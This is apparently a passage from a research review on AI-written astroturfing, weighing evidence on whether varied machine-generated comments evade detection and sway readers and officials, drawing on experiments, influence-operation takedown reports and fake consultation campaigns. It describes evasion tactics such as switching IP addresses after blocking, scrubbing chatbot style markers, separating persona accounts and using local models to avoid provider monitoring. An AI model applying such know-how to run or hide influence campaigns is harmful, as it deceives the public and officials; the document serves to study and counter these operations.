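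Varied arguments should make a meaning-based detector less effective. If 100 comments all make the same argument, 4,950 pairs of comments share an argument. If the comments divide evenly among ten arguments, 450 pairs do, which is 91% fewer. That might still be enough for a detector that needs only a few close matches. The result would depend on how many similar pairs genuine commenters produce, since genuine opponents of a fee share arguments too.

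Researchers could test this by adapting the Telegram design to compare three campaigns. One would repeat a single argument, another would use a published diversity method to vary its arguments, and the third would use a chatbot given a list of arguments. If detectors found the two varied campaigns equally often, the published method would add little to an operator's chances of avoiding detection. If they found the campaign using the published method much less often than the one using the list, the experiment would directly support Tripto and colleagues' concern.

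## Experiments on readers and public officials

A fake comment that gets past moderators still has to influence someone. More varied text could make that more likely, because readers might find ten different arguments more convincing than one argument made ten times, and officials might take differently worded letters for the views of independent people. Psychologists were studying the first possibility decades before language models existed, though they used a few speakers or articles instead of a comment thread.

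### Several people with several arguments

Harkins and Petty (1981), in *Effects of Source Magnification of Cognitive Effort on Attitudes*, varied the number of speakers and the number of arguments independently. Students heard either one or three people give either one or three arguments. They were most persuaded when three people each gave a different argument, and less persuaded when three people repeated one argument or one person gave all three.

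The usual explanation is that a new speaker gives people a reason to pay attention. As *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch, 2020) summarises it, people ration their mental effort, and they expect several sources to draw on separate knowledge but think they know a single speaker's perspective after the first argument. In later work by Harkins and Petty, the extra attention appeared only when the researchers described the sources as independent or as having different perspectives.

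This finding is probably the best psychological support for Tripto and colleagues' worry. A crowd of invented residents who each raise a different objection to a fee resembles the most persuasive condition, provided readers take them for independent people. However, that condition used only three arguments, and any current chatbot can list three objections to a fee. An organiser therefore has a reason to vary the arguments but little need for a new method of doing so.

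Extra attention can also backfire, because people who think harder about an argument are more likely to notice if it is weak. Harkins and Petty found that using several sources made weak arguments less persuasive. In one study in *The paradox of argument strength* (2024), people who read one strong argument for a railway project had an average attitude score of 3.75. Those who read the same argument along with three weak ones averaged 3.47, and those who read only the weak ones averaged 2.70. A companion study on another topic found no such drop, so the effect may depend on the topic.

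An organiser who asks a model for 200 distinct objections to a fee will probably get the good ones early and increasingly weak ones after that. The most varied set of comments may therefore not be the most persuasive, at least to someone who reads many of them.

### When repetition is enough

A campaign might not need to vary its arguments. *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) tested whether people give less weight to agreement when everyone who agrees relies on the same source. Its five experiments each had 240 participants in the United States.

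In the first experiment, participants read invented news articles about Japan's economy. One group read four articles predicting that the economy would keep improving, each citing a different expert, and one article predicting that it would not. A second group read the same mix, but the four optimistic articles all cited the same expert. A third group read only one article on each side. Everyone then rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed that the economy would keep improving.

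The other experiments changed the topic or drew more attention to the sources. The table shows how much higher the average rating was than in the group that read one article on each side.

| Experiment | Four articles, four sources | Four articles, one source |
|---|---|---|
| News articles about Japan's economy | +15 | +13 |
| Student essays about a Swedish tax | +12 | +11 |
| Japan again, with readers naming the sources before rating | +14 | +11 |
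| Japan again, among readers who had said that separate sources are more believable | +20 | +14 |
| News articles about a bear on a school campus | +23 | +4 |

In the first four experiments, a single source cited four times was nearly as convincing as four separate sources, and the difference was not statistically significant. Most participants could identify the sources they had seen, so inattention does not explain this result. The fourth experiment is less decisive than the others because it compared only about 40 people per group and could easily have missed a real six-point difference. When the most extreme ratings were removed from the third experiment, Yousif and colleagues found some sign that readers partly discounted the repeated source.

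When four articles all relied on the same student's word that there was a bear on campus, readers treated them as little better than one article. People seem to recognise that repeating a sighting adds no new evidence, but less readily when the claim is about a forecast or policy. Most consultation comments concern policies, whereas a product review is closer to a sighting because it reports what the writer saw or used.

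These results suggest that an astroturfer can gain support by adding voices, even if they all say the same thing. The astroturfer also has an advantage over the experimenters, because the articles openly named their shared source and a fake crowd hides it. The repeated articles gave the same information in slightly different words, so the study does not show how readers respond to identical text. It shows that light rewording can be enough, and a chatbot can do that with a simple prompt.

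The later experiments conflict somewhat with Harkins and Petty, who found that three speakers gained little by repeating one argument. One possible reason is that participants in the later experiments also read an opposing article. Adding three articles on one side turned a tie into a four-to-one majority, which could influence people even if the articles contained nothing new.

Repetition may also work by making a claim familiar. Roggeveen and Johar compare two explanations for why people believe repeated statements more than new ones. Familiar statements may feel truer, or people may assume that several sources have endorsed them. *Experimental and Meta-Analytic Evidence That Source Variability of Misinformation Does Not Increase Eyewitness Suggestibility* (2023) supports the familiarity explanation, at least for memories of an event. Across eight measurements, false details from several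 supposed witnesses misled people no more than the same details repeated by one. If opinions work the same way, a single persistent account could have much of the effect of many accounts, though judging what the public wants is a different task from remembering an event.

Having more supporters does not always help either. Schmid and colleagues showed 887 people mock television discussions about vaccination against an invented disease. Some versions had three scientific advocates and three vaccine deniers, and others had five advocates and one denier. The researchers found no evidence that the larger majority reduced the denier's influence, even in the experiment where every guest spoke. A warning about the misleading effect of false balance did reduce it. The first experiment used psychology students, and the researchers limit their conclusion about warnings to highly educated people, so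 a general audience might respond differently.

Variety could still help astroturfing by making the people in a fake crowd seem independent. Connor Desai, Xie and Hayes (2022) argued in *Getting to the Source of the Illusion of Consensus* that people fail to give extra weight to genuine consensus partly because they are unsure whether the original sources are independent. When the researchers made that independence clear, participants trusted separate sources more than one repeated source. Distinct voices and arguments might make a fake crowd seem independent too, although the experiments did not test this with comments. For ordinary readers, then, the apparent number of people probably matters more than the number of arguments, and variety helps mainly by making those people seem separate.

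### Machine-written comments to a Medicaid consultation

Two experiments with early language models tested public officials' systems and judgement more directly. In *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites* (2019), Max Weiss tested whether a US agency's website would accept a large number of generated comments. The agency was consulting on Idaho's request to add work reporting requirements to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes.

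Weiss started with 18,896 public comments from 21 earlier consultations on similar proposals in 17 states. Weiss removed duplicates, replaced the names of places and governors with Idaho's, and used the comments to train the smallest version of GPT-2, a free model that OpenAI had released that year. The model generated 179,034 unique comments. Weiss read 2,082 of them and kept 1,001 that were relevant and coherent.

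Between 26 and 30 October, a program submitted all 1,001 generated comments at irregular intervals. The website blocked the computer's internet address after 897, so the program sent the rest through addresses in Seattle and Frankfurt. The generated comments made up 55.3% of the 1,810 the agency received. Weiss told the agency about the experiment on the first working day after the consultation closed, and withdrew the comments.

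The usable share was 48%, well above the 25% at which Musser later estimated that a model would save a propagandist money. Weiss estimated that the whole operation, apart from the follow-up survey, cost less than $100. Even a weak model could therefore cheaply produce enough comments to outnumber the public's in a small consultation. The website's form had no CAPTCHA and accepted hundreds of comments from one address, so the text had little to do with the site's failure to stop them.

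For the survey, Weiss recruited people online and first asked them to classify six comments, three of which were obviously machine-written. Of 198 people, 90 made more than one mistake and could not continue. The other 108 each judged 20 comments from a pool of 50 generated comments and 50 from the public. They were right 49.63% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed.

Readers labelled about 69% of the generated comments and 67% of the comments from the public as human, so they usually guessed "human" whatever they were reading. Some of the genuine comments that readers mistook for machine-written had odd brackets, capital letters or leftover instructions such as "[Insert Comment Here]", which probably came from campaign forms.

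Weiss showed that individual comments could pass as human, but readers judged them one at a time and never had to decide whether a batch came from one organiser. Selecting the comments by hand also improved their quality. The set was fairly varied, with comments for and against the proposal and arguments about cost, paperwork, morality and personal hardship. Weiss did not compare it with a more repetitive set, so the experiment cannot show how much the variety helped.

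### Emails to state legislators

Replies from a legislator's office give researchers a rough measure of whether staff take a letter seriously. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner used this measure in a 2020 field experiment, which they describe in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* (2023). They had students write left-wing and right-wing letters on each of six issues, including gun control, taxes and policing. They trained GPT-3, then OpenAI's best language model, on these letters and had it write new ones. They sent 32,398 emails, some written by students and some by the model, to about 7,200 state legislators.

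Legislators replied to AI-written emails only about two percentage points less often than to emails written by students. Response rates were almost identical for gun control and health policy. For education, the AI-written emails had a slightly higher response rate, but the difference was not statistically significant. Legislators replied less often to AI-written emails about policing, reproductive rights and taxes, by at most about four points.

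A few emails contained telltale mistakes. One began, "My name is Rebecca Johnson, and I am a single father", which made at least one legislator suspicious. GPT-3 also had trouble keeping to a right-wing position on guns. Kreps and Kriner point out that an organiser could have a person check each email for such mistakes, but that would give up much of the advantage of automation.

A reply is an imperfect measure of influence, because an office may answer a letter without recording the sender's opinion or telling the legislator about it. The experiment also provides little evidence about large volumes of messages. Each legislator received an average of four or five emails, so staff had almost no opportunity to notice the model repeating itself. As in the Medicaid experiment, the researchers tested whether individual messages could pass as genuine, and found that most could. This result, from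 a 2020 model, supports the claim by Ahmed and colleagues that models could already produce convincing fake engagement.

### What newer models have changed

Both experiments are now mainly of historical interest. An organiser no longer needs thousands of old comments for training, because a current chatbot can write about a local proposal from a short description. It rarely makes a mistake like the single father called Rebecca, so sending its output unread is far less risky. Kreps and Kriner advised staff to be suspicious of letters that lack details about the district, but that advice now helps little because a chatbot can easily add the name of a street or a school.

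Recent research suggests that people still do no better than chance at distinguishing many kinds of short AI-written text from human writing. *Large Language Models as "Hidden Persuaders"* (Meng, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) found that people asked to tell genuine product reviews from AI-written ones were right 50.8% of the time. *Human Heuristics for AI-Generated Language Are Flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2023) reports six experiments in which 4,600 people could not reliably identify AI-generated personal profiles of the kinds found on dating, job and home rental sites. Participants tended to associate family topics, contractions and the first person with human writers, so AI text that uses more of these can seem human.

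Text from better models is not always harder to recognise. The readers in *When Detection Fails* were somewhat better at recognising posts by the unmodified GPT-4o than Weiss's readers were at recognising comments by GPT-2, a far weaker model. The two studies used different texts and readers, so the comparison is only suggestive. One plausible reason for the difference is that GPT-2 had learned from real public comments and copied their rough style, whereas a chatbot has a polished style of its own. That would also explain why GPT-4o became harder to recognise after fine-tuning.

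A more varied voice could help a chatbot in the same way, by moving its comments away from that recognisable style, as the naturalness ratings in Tripto and colleagues' experiment suggest. But variety can do little to make single comments harder to detect, because readers' judgements of them are already close to chance. It can help more when someone compares many comments, though few experiments on human readers have tested this.

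### Form letters and individual letters

Officials who read a lot of mail do make such comparisons. Kreps and Kriner explain that politicians have long treated letters as evidence of public concern because writing one takes effort. The signal is particularly strong when several constituents make the same points. A form letter takes very little effort, so an official can reasonably give it less weight. An AI-written letter takes just as little effort but looks like one that took more.

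There is some evidence that officials discount form letters. In surveys by the Congressional Management Foundation, a non-profit, US congressional staff said they expect individually written emails to influence an undecided member more than form emails. The surveys recorded staff expectations and did not observe members' behaviour.

In *Lost in the Flood?*, Steven Balla and colleagues examined campaigns of identical and nearly identical comments on rules proposed by the Environmental Protection Agency. They found the agency generally less responsive to these campaigns than to other comments, but it is unclear how much the wording mattered. Comments from companies and specialist groups often contain technical evidence, and an agency may respond to that evidence rather than to the comment being individually written. Varying the wording of form letters would not add such evidence.

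The law also limits the effect of sending many comments to a US consultation. Weiss explains that agencies have to consider and respond to significant comments but can disregard duplicates. In principle, 10,000 paraphrases of an argument therefore add nothing to the original. Forty different arguments could each require an answer, so variety of meaning might create a lot of work for the agency. But an organiser could do this without a fake crowd, by having a lawyer put all 40 in one submission under a real name.

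The GW Regulatory Studies Center (2023), at George Washington University, argued soon after ChatGPT appeared that the tool was unlikely to cause new problems for federal consultations, given existing safeguards and practices. This argument is more convincing for rules decided on technical evidence than for rules where officials or the press pay attention to the number of comments. Balla and colleagues, in *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* (2022), describe how a process that insiders once dominated now sometimes attracts millions of comments, often through organised campaigns. At that volume, someone has to sort the comments before anyone can consider what they say.

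Varied text seems most likely to help astroturfers when analysts sort comments. After the 2017 net neutrality consultation, analysts set aside duplicated comments and treated the remaining ones, fewer than 800,000 of 22 million, as likely to be genuine. Individually worded fake comments would have been among those remaining. They would also take longer to read. People in Weiss's survey spent an average of 13.5 seconds on each comment. At that speed, one person would need 75 hours to read 20,000 different letters, whereas an official can read a form letter once and count the copies.

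How much a diversity method helps an organiser depends on what they would otherwise send. Suppose an office receives 500 fake emails and gives each one it recognises as part of a campaign a tenth of the weight of an individual email. If all 500 are copies of a form letter and staff recognise them all, they count as much as 50 individual emails. If a plainly prompted chatbot writes them and staff recognise 40%, they count as much as 320. If a diversity method lowers that share to 10%, they count as much as 455. Switching from a form letter to a chatbot therefore adds the equivalent of 270 individual emails, and the diversity method adds another 135.

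These figures are invented, and the result depends on how often staff recognise a chatbot's letters as a campaign. Researchers could measure that by giving staff batches of letters, some from a plain chatbot and some from a varied one, and asking how many people wrote each batch. If staff rarely recognise the plain chatbot's letters as a campaign, the judgement of Ahmed and colleagues holds for officials too. A busy office might well miss the repetition, particularly if the letters arrive over several weeks among other mail.

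The kind of variety also matters. A legislator trying to learn what constituents care about may be most impressed by 500 people who make the same complaint in their own words, while 500 different complaints could make it unclear what the public wants. Ahmed and colleagues' method is designed to vary the gist of a comment, so it may be less useful for a campaign aimed at legislators than for one meant to create a lively comment thread.

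Officials may also stop treating individual wording as a sign of effort. Kreps and Kriner expect them to discount the volume of mail and rely more on polls and town meetings. *The Second Order Effects of LLMs and Generative AI on Political Communication* (Schiff, Schiff and Dietrich, 2025) covers such indirect effects, including what happens when people know that AI may have drafted a message. If officials came to suspect every well-written letter, varied text would help an organiser less, but residents who wrote their own letters would also lose influence.

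## What investigators found in operations on social platforms

Past astroturfing campaigns can show which step held their operators back. Companies that sell access to language models are well placed to study these campaigns because they can read an operator's prompts, search for the resulting text online and examine the accounts that posted it. OpenAI exposed 30 covert influence operations in the two and a half years to October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

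OpenAI rates most of these operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far the material spreads. A Category 1 operation stays on one platform, and a Category 2 operation uses several. In both categories, there is little sign that real people passed the material on. In Category 4, the material gets into mainstream media. The scale does not measure whether anybody changed their mind.

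### Comments in bulk

The operation that most resembles the fake comment threads in the dispute was a campaign promoting President Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) named it "High Five" and linked it to Comm&Sense Inc, a Philippine marketing company. The operator had ChatGPT analyse social media posts about the country's politics and suggest themes for replies, then asked it for large batches of comments on each theme, typically no more than ten words long.

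Tripto and colleagues tested nearly the same arrangement. They gave one model a different topic for each batch, which produced most of the available variety in meaning. A marketing company using an ordinary chatbot was therefore already doing much of what a diversity method offers. Nobody measured how varied the company's comments were, but the case supports Ahmed and colleagues' view of what operators can do without new research.

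The operator posted thousands of these comments on TikTok and Facebook, but none that OpenAI found got beyond single digits in replies, likes or shares, and most got none. According to its prompts, the operator aimed to flood comment sections on Facebook. It generated several hundred comments for one post by the broadcaster ABS-CBN News, but that post received about 23,000 in all. Even 500 fake comments would be only about 2% of that total, however varied their wording.

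Likes are a poor measure of a fake crowd's influence, though, because a viewer can notice a friendly crowd without liking any of its comments. On TikTok, dozens of accounts commented under the operation's own videos, perhaps to make its five channels look popular. The channels had between 6,000 and 12,000 followers each, and their videos got anywhere from under 100 to over a million views. Some of those views may also have been fake, so it is unclear how many real people saw the comments or whether they would have noticed any repetition.

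In another 2025 case, a Chinese operation that OpenAI called "Sneer Review", fake comments made up most of the comments a viewer saw on one video. The network posted the video on TikTok, falsely accusing Mahrang Baloch, a Pakistani activist, of appearing in a pornographic film. It used ChatGPT to write 220 comments, and the video displayed 199 comments in total. At most about 90% of the fake comments stayed up, since some of the 199 may have been genuine. This is the closest figure to a survival rate in OpenAI's reports. If the true rate was near 90%, more varied text could have raised it very little.

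The same network generated dozens of comments criticizing a Taiwanese game about resistance to the Chinese Communist Party, then an article claiming that the game had met a widespread backlash. Readers of the article might never see the comments, so it mattered little if the comments looked alike.

The table compares these two operations with four others that relied heavily on short posts or comments. The later cases come from OpenAI's *Operation "Nine–emdash Line"* (2025), *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) and *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026).

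| Operation | What the model wrote | Clues that linked the accounts | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| High Five (Philippines) | Thousands of very short comments, sorted by theme | The same videos on five channels; commenters with 0–10 followers | Single digits at most |
| Sneer Review (China) | Comments and replies in three languages; internal reviews | Names in unrelated alphabets; main accounts apparently created for a single post | About 10,000 views per main tweet and 25,000 likes on two videos, some probably fake |
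| STORM-2035 (probably Iran) | Tweets, about a dozen at a time | Copied profile pictures; a "Scottish" account that posted in Spanish | 150–350 views and no likes per typical tweet |
| Nine–emdash Line (China) | Posts in English and Cantonese | Images and hashtags from past operations; stock profile photos | Minimal, often only from the network itself |
| Trolling Stone (several countries) | Articles about an alleged cult leader and comments on them | "Argentine" news pages with managers in Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay | Single digits on Facebook; some articles in regional news |
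| Tech and Tariffs (China) | Short comments and cartoons | New accounts that quoted the same post within hours | Little or none |

### What gave the operations away

Almost none of these clues involve repeated wording. Most concern the accounts or how they behaved, which better text would not change. In "Nine–emdash Line", ChatGPT wrote both one account's comment attacking Hong Kong democracy activists and another account's reply defending them. Although the two comments took opposite sides, OpenAI found that every account that had engaged with the original post belonged to the network.

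Philstar.com, a Philippine news site, independently found part of that network on X. OpenAI attributes the discovery to the accounts' persistence and volume. The accounts had kept posting after OpenAI banned their operators from ChatGPT.

"Tech and Tariffs" better shows what rewording can hide. From late 2025, a group of X accounts posted variations on a false story that someone had compromised their ChatGPT data and that their lives had suffered. OpenAI found no sign that its own models had written these posts. It connected the accounts to the wider operation because they repeatedly amplified the operation's posts, and because accounts from both groups quoted the same stranger's tweet within a few hours. Independently of OpenAI's investigation, X appears to have suspended all the accounts that quoted the tweet, including those that had posted different versions of the false story.

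When text does give an operation away, the clue tends to be its style. "Nine–emdash Line" got its name from the em-dashes that ChatGPT favours, and by 2026 operators were trying to get rid of them. The user behind "No Bell", a probably Russian operation aimed at Africa, sometimes asked ChatGPT to leave them out and to write like a human journalist. OpenAI compared one article published on a Ghanaian news site with the original and found that someone had deleted the dashes, leaving the sentences garbled.

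Operators in another Russian campaign told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic sign of where they came from. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how they used the resulting posts to promote the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank. An article on the institute's website, which ChatGPT had not written, called Germany's traffic-light coalition the "Svetofor coalition", after the Slavic word for a traffic light. Investigators sampled 36 articles from the site and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere.

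These operators asked for text that sounded less like a chatbot or a foreigner. They could get that with a single instruction and still have a hundred comments that sounded alike. None of the published cases shows an operator complaining that the comments resembled each other.

Some operators also exposed themselves by using ChatGPT for office work. The operators of the "Sneer Review" network had it write a performance review that listed the platforms they targeted and the steps for maintaining accounts, and the network's behaviour on social media closely matched it. An operator who uses a commercial model at every stage of a campaign gives the company that runs the model more chances to detect the campaign.

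The published clues may not be the ones that started the investigations. OpenAI credits Meta with the lead for "No Bell" and for "Uncle Spam", a Chinese operation that argued both sides of the American debate on tariffs, but it seldom explains what first drew its attention to the other accounts. A platform's filter for similar text could also have removed many comments before any investigator looked for them, and these reports would not include those removals. The cases show that operations using varied text leave plenty of other evidence, but they don't show how much repetition hurts an operation.

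### One prompt, very different audiences

In "Fish Food", an operation connected to the Russian media network Rybar, an operator generated seven tweets with one prompt, and six X accounts each posted one of them. The most viewed tweet, from an account with more than 600,000 followers, got over 150,000 views, while the least viewed, from an account with 827 followers, got 57. OpenAI concluded that follower counts probably mattered more than the fact that a model wrote the tweets.

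The follower and view counts fit that conclusion, though followers don't explain everything. The larger account had about 725 times as many followers, but its tweet got about 2,600 times as many views. The remaining factor of three to four could come from the wording, more active followers or X's recommendation system. Even if it all came from the wording, the choice of account would still have mattered far more. However, six tweets are a very small sample, and nobody checked how many followers or viewers were real.

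OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, from October 2026, describes an Iranian operation that used ChatGPT both to plant articles and to write comments in bulk. The operators got almost 100 articles into small and medium-sized outlets under the names of seven invented authors, which put that part of the campaign in Category 4. The same operators' comments drew little engagement and stayed in Category 2, Bot Mutiny reports.

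The company's other cases show the same contrast. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), campaigns that placed stories in established media seem to have reached more people than those that relied on fake accounts. A Russian operation in Latin America reached the furthest, though it mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to its managers. By their own account, its operators impersonated an education authority and tricked Peruvian schools into holding events that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. This took one plausible email and no network of fake accounts. News of an event reached Poland, where a member of the European Parliament responded.

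In an interview carried by Michigan Public (2024), Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, called distribution the main problem that AI leaves unsolved. OpenAI has an interest in describing its models as a minor aid to propagandists, but the figures for individual posts support Nimmo's argument, and they come largely from the platforms' public counters.

Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, thought AI had helped more. He told NPR that a few years earlier the Iranian operators would have struggled to write articles authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. But his argument is about quality, and good writing can succeed here without variety because an editor who receives a single pitch has nothing to compare it with. If Linvill is right, the case is evidence for Ahmed and colleagues' claim that existing models already provide what an operator most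 needs.

### Lasting personas and the swarm forecast

A service that Anthropic exposed in 2025 is probably the closest published example of the AI swarms that Schroeder, Cha and colleagues predicted. It used Claude, Anthropic's model, to run more than 100 political personas on Facebook and X for several clients. Claude wrote comments in each persona's voice and also decided whether a persona should comment on, like or share a post.

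The personas interacted with tens of thousands of genuine accounts, but Anthropic found no post that went viral. The service seems to have aimed for a lasting presence instead of sudden popularity, so the lack of a viral post doesn't mean it failed. The number of accounts is also a weak sign of success, because some of those people may have ignored the personas' replies. The service differed from an ordinary comment campaign mainly in how it handled identity and posting. Distinct voices were useful because each account had to stay consistent with its history.

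Chinese operators had similar ambitions in 2026. Their campaign, which OpenAI named "Data Center Bandwagon", blamed American data centres for higher electricity bills. OpenAI thinks the operators worked for a private technology company with provincial governments as clients. In one work report, they recommended building trustworthy personas with posts about daily life, creating backup accounts and keeping each account's activity separate, so that Facebook would not detect coordination. They also asked ChatGPT for code to log in to several platforms and manage interactions there.

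As described, this matches much of the swarm forecast. But the operators still relied on people to plan and direct the work, and OpenAI found no evidence that the campaign spread meaningfully beyond its own accounts. The operators' report may describe what they hoped to do, or what they thought a client wanted to hear.

A much larger Chinese effort depended even more on human labour. One ChatGPT user, whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement, described "cyber special operations" with 300 operators in a single province. The user's unit had made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of them (under 0.3%) had received more than 300 shares or comments. These figures come from the operators, who had every reason to exaggerate their success.

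The same user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, and the operation apparently went ahead without it. The user said platforms took down almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days. The YouTube videos that OpenAI found had single-digit views, and the most popular meme on Pixiv, a Japanese art site, had 108 views. A distinctive hashtag made the posts easy to find. The operators later changed it to more natural Japanese, but shared accounts and pictures linked the two versions.

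These cases are consistent with the finding by Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues that fully autonomous swarms had yet to appear at scale. Operators have had lasting personas, automated posting and help from capable models, and have often still failed to find an audience. This does not refute the forecast, which is about what operators could build.

### A propaganda site before and after AI

Takedown reports describe a campaign at one moment, so they can't show what changed when its operators adopted AI. *Generative Propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, PNAS Nexus, 2025) examined such a change at DCWeekly, a site with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet. The site largely copied articles from other publications until September 2023, when it began rewriting them with an OpenAI model.

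After the switch, the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects. In the group's survey experiment, people read articles from before or after the switch, and the later articles were about as persuasive as the earlier ones.

This study comes closest to a before-and-after measure of variety in a live operation, but it measures variety of subject, which is not the kind in dispute. A fake newspaper looks more genuine when it covers sport and business as well as politics, whereas a thousand fake objections to a fee all have to be about the fee. Covering many subjects is also easy for a site that rewrites other people's news, because the original articles supply them.

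The study compares DCWeekly before and after it moved from copying articles to using a general-purpose model. It did not compare an ordinary model with one modified to write more varied text. If anything, the result suggests that an ordinary model was enough to broaden the site's coverage. Because the study covers a single site over time, other changes in its staffing or in the news could explain some of the difference.

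### Four months on r/changemyview

On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind, which is a more direct measure of persuasion than likes or views. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich tested AI-written arguments there without telling the forum's members or moderators.

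The researchers' accounts posted 1,783 AI-written comments. Some presented invented personal experience as real, and the supposed speakers included a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For part of the experiment, the researchers used another model to infer each original poster's age, gender and politics so that they could tailor the reply. They checked each comment before posting it.

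In a draft paper, they reported that the AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human comments did, and that no user had raised concerns that AI might be behind the accounts. The comparison with human comments is rough, since not all ordinary members write to win a delta. Some of the people who awarded deltas may also have been persuaded more by a false life story than by the argument.

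The experiment came to light because the researchers told the moderators about it afterward. The moderators announced it to the forum in April 2025, listed 13 of the accounts and complained to the university. Many members were furious that researchers had experimented on them without consent. Reddit's chief legal officer called the study morally and legally wrong. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish.

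The experiment offers evidence for both sides of the dispute over varied text. It shows that AI comments could stay up for months in a forum with active moderators and affect real people, whereas "High Five" drew only single-digit likes. But each comment answered a different person's post, so the variety came largely from the posts, and readers had little occasion to compare the comments. The accounts also had a ready audience, because the forum's members had asked for replies. The Zurich team did not test the different problem of making a hundred people seem to agree under one news story.

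### The campaigns that nobody caught

If the Zurich researchers had kept quiet, their accounts might never have appeared in any count of AI campaigns. Investigators can describe only the operations they find, and the ones they miss are probably better than average. Investigators could therefore be missing the kind of campaign that Tripto and colleagues worry about.

Suppose 80 repetitive campaigns and 20 varied ones are active. If investigators find and describe 40 of the repetitive campaigns but only one of the varied ones, varied campaigns will make up about 2% of the published cases, although they are 20% of the total. If varied campaigns also reach more people than repetitive ones, the published figures for reach will be too low.

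Investigators who search a platform for similar posts will tend to miss varied campaigns. How badly this distorts the OpenAI cases depends on how the company finds them. OpenAI can start from the prompts, where a request for 50 comments in 50 different voices is at least as conspicuous as a request for 50 comments. It can then search for the exact text that its model produced. In "Fish Food", this led investigators to X and Telegram accounts with no declared connection to Rybar. Varying the text does not protect an operator from this kind of search unless someone rewrites the comments before posting them.

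The more serious gap concerns operators who avoid commercial models. The user who described the "cyber special operations" reported that teams had experimented with DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models they could run on their own computers, where the developers cannot read their prompts. Operators who take this precaution may well be more careful about their text and accounts too. If so, the published cases come disproportionately from careless operators.

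In *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI*, a blog post on the "High Five" batch of cases, Schneier (2025) expected operators to run their own models by the following year, which would end this kind of visibility. That has not fully happened, since OpenAI was still finding operations in June, August and October 2026. Two of them came from China, where good open models are easy to get. OpenAI could not explain why those operators had chosen ChatGPT, and its reports cannot show how many others had already left.

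Low engagement in the known cases is good evidence that generated comments often fail, but much weaker evidence about how often they succeed. Platforms could get better evidence by picking comment threads at random and investigating every account in them, whether or not it looked suspicious. The share of fake accounts found this way would not depend on what had already attracted attention, although even a thorough investigation would miss some of them.

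## Cases of fake responses to public consultations

Public consultations provide better evidence about the effect of astroturfing than social platforms do, because officials invite responses until a fixed date and then adopt, change or drop a proposal. For each of five cases from 2017 to 2026, the useful comparison is with a campaign that used the same names and submission method but sent more varied text.

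### Net neutrality: templates and borrowed names

The FCC received more than 22 million comments in 2017 on its plan to repeal the net neutrality rules. New York Attorney General Letitia James concluded in 2021 that about 18 million of them were fake. The broadband industry's campaign for repeal produced about 8.5 million of the fake comments, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*. Another 9.3 million supported the rules, and a college student sent 7.7 million of those using software that generated names.

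According to the Attorney General's report, the industry's campaign was meant to create the appearance of "widespread grassroots support" for repeal (Common Dreams, 2021). It relied on lead generators, marketing companies that collect people's contact details. James said that they lured people to their websites with freebies, took their identities and made up their responses (WBFO, 2021). The lead generators received more than $4 million (Today's General Counsel, *AG Report*, 2021), or about half a dollar per comment. That is more than the cost of a human-written post, which is 36 cents at the midpoints of Musser's ranges. But the comments followed templates, so the industry was paying almost entirely for names rather than writing.

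The New York Attorney General's report opens with a comment submitted under the name of Kenneth Langsam of Nassau, New York, who had died seven years before the FCC received it, according to beSpacific's *Fake Comments*. Investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies directly knew of the fraud and did not find that they had broken New York law, Law&Crime reports. Two years later, the Attorney General fined some of the suppliers in a settlement that Techdirt's *NY AG Doles Out Wrist Slap Fine To Companies* (2023) criticized as far too mild.

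More varied text would almost certainly not have changed the FCC's decision to repeal the rules that December. The commission's chairman, Ajit Pai, already favoured repeal, and the fake comments on the two sides roughly cancelled out.

Varied text could have made the comments much harder to interpret, though, because analysts sorted them by setting duplicates aside. If they couldn't have done that, anyone who wanted to know what the public thought would have had to check the names on the comments. The Attorney General's office did check names, but published its findings more than three years after the vote. An ordinary chatbot would have been enough to get past a search for duplicates, and current diversity methods work least well in sets this large.

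### Two bot floods about vaping

In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked for comments on flavours in vaping products. Between 8 and 11 June, a single bot sent at least 255,000 comments against vaping, nearly half of the roughly 525,000 the agency received, according to the Washington Examiner's *FDA hit with bot-generated wave of fake comments on flavored vapor products*. Regulator Watch, a group that follows vaping regulation, noticed the surge and identified the fakes partly by recurring phrases, such as a claim that e-cigarettes had "quickly skyrocketed in popularity among teens". Technical staff traced the bot to four internet addresses.

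More varied text would have removed the recurring phrases but would not have disguised an average of 64,000 comments from each address in four days. It is also unclear what the operator stood to gain, because an FDA spokesman said that the comment process "is not a vote" and that the number of fake submissions did not affect it.

Bots submitted a larger share of the responses to a UK consultation in October 2023 on the government's plans for a "smokefree generation" and on youth vaping, including restrictions on disposable vapes. The Department of Health and Social Care received 118,756 responses and classed 90,835 of them (76%) as fraudulent. Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) reports that every response the department attributed to bots consisted of multiple-choice answers, with nothing in the free-text boxes. All but two of them answered only three questions, and more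 than 99.9% opposed the restrictions. Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore analysed the episode in *Tobacco Control* in October 2026.
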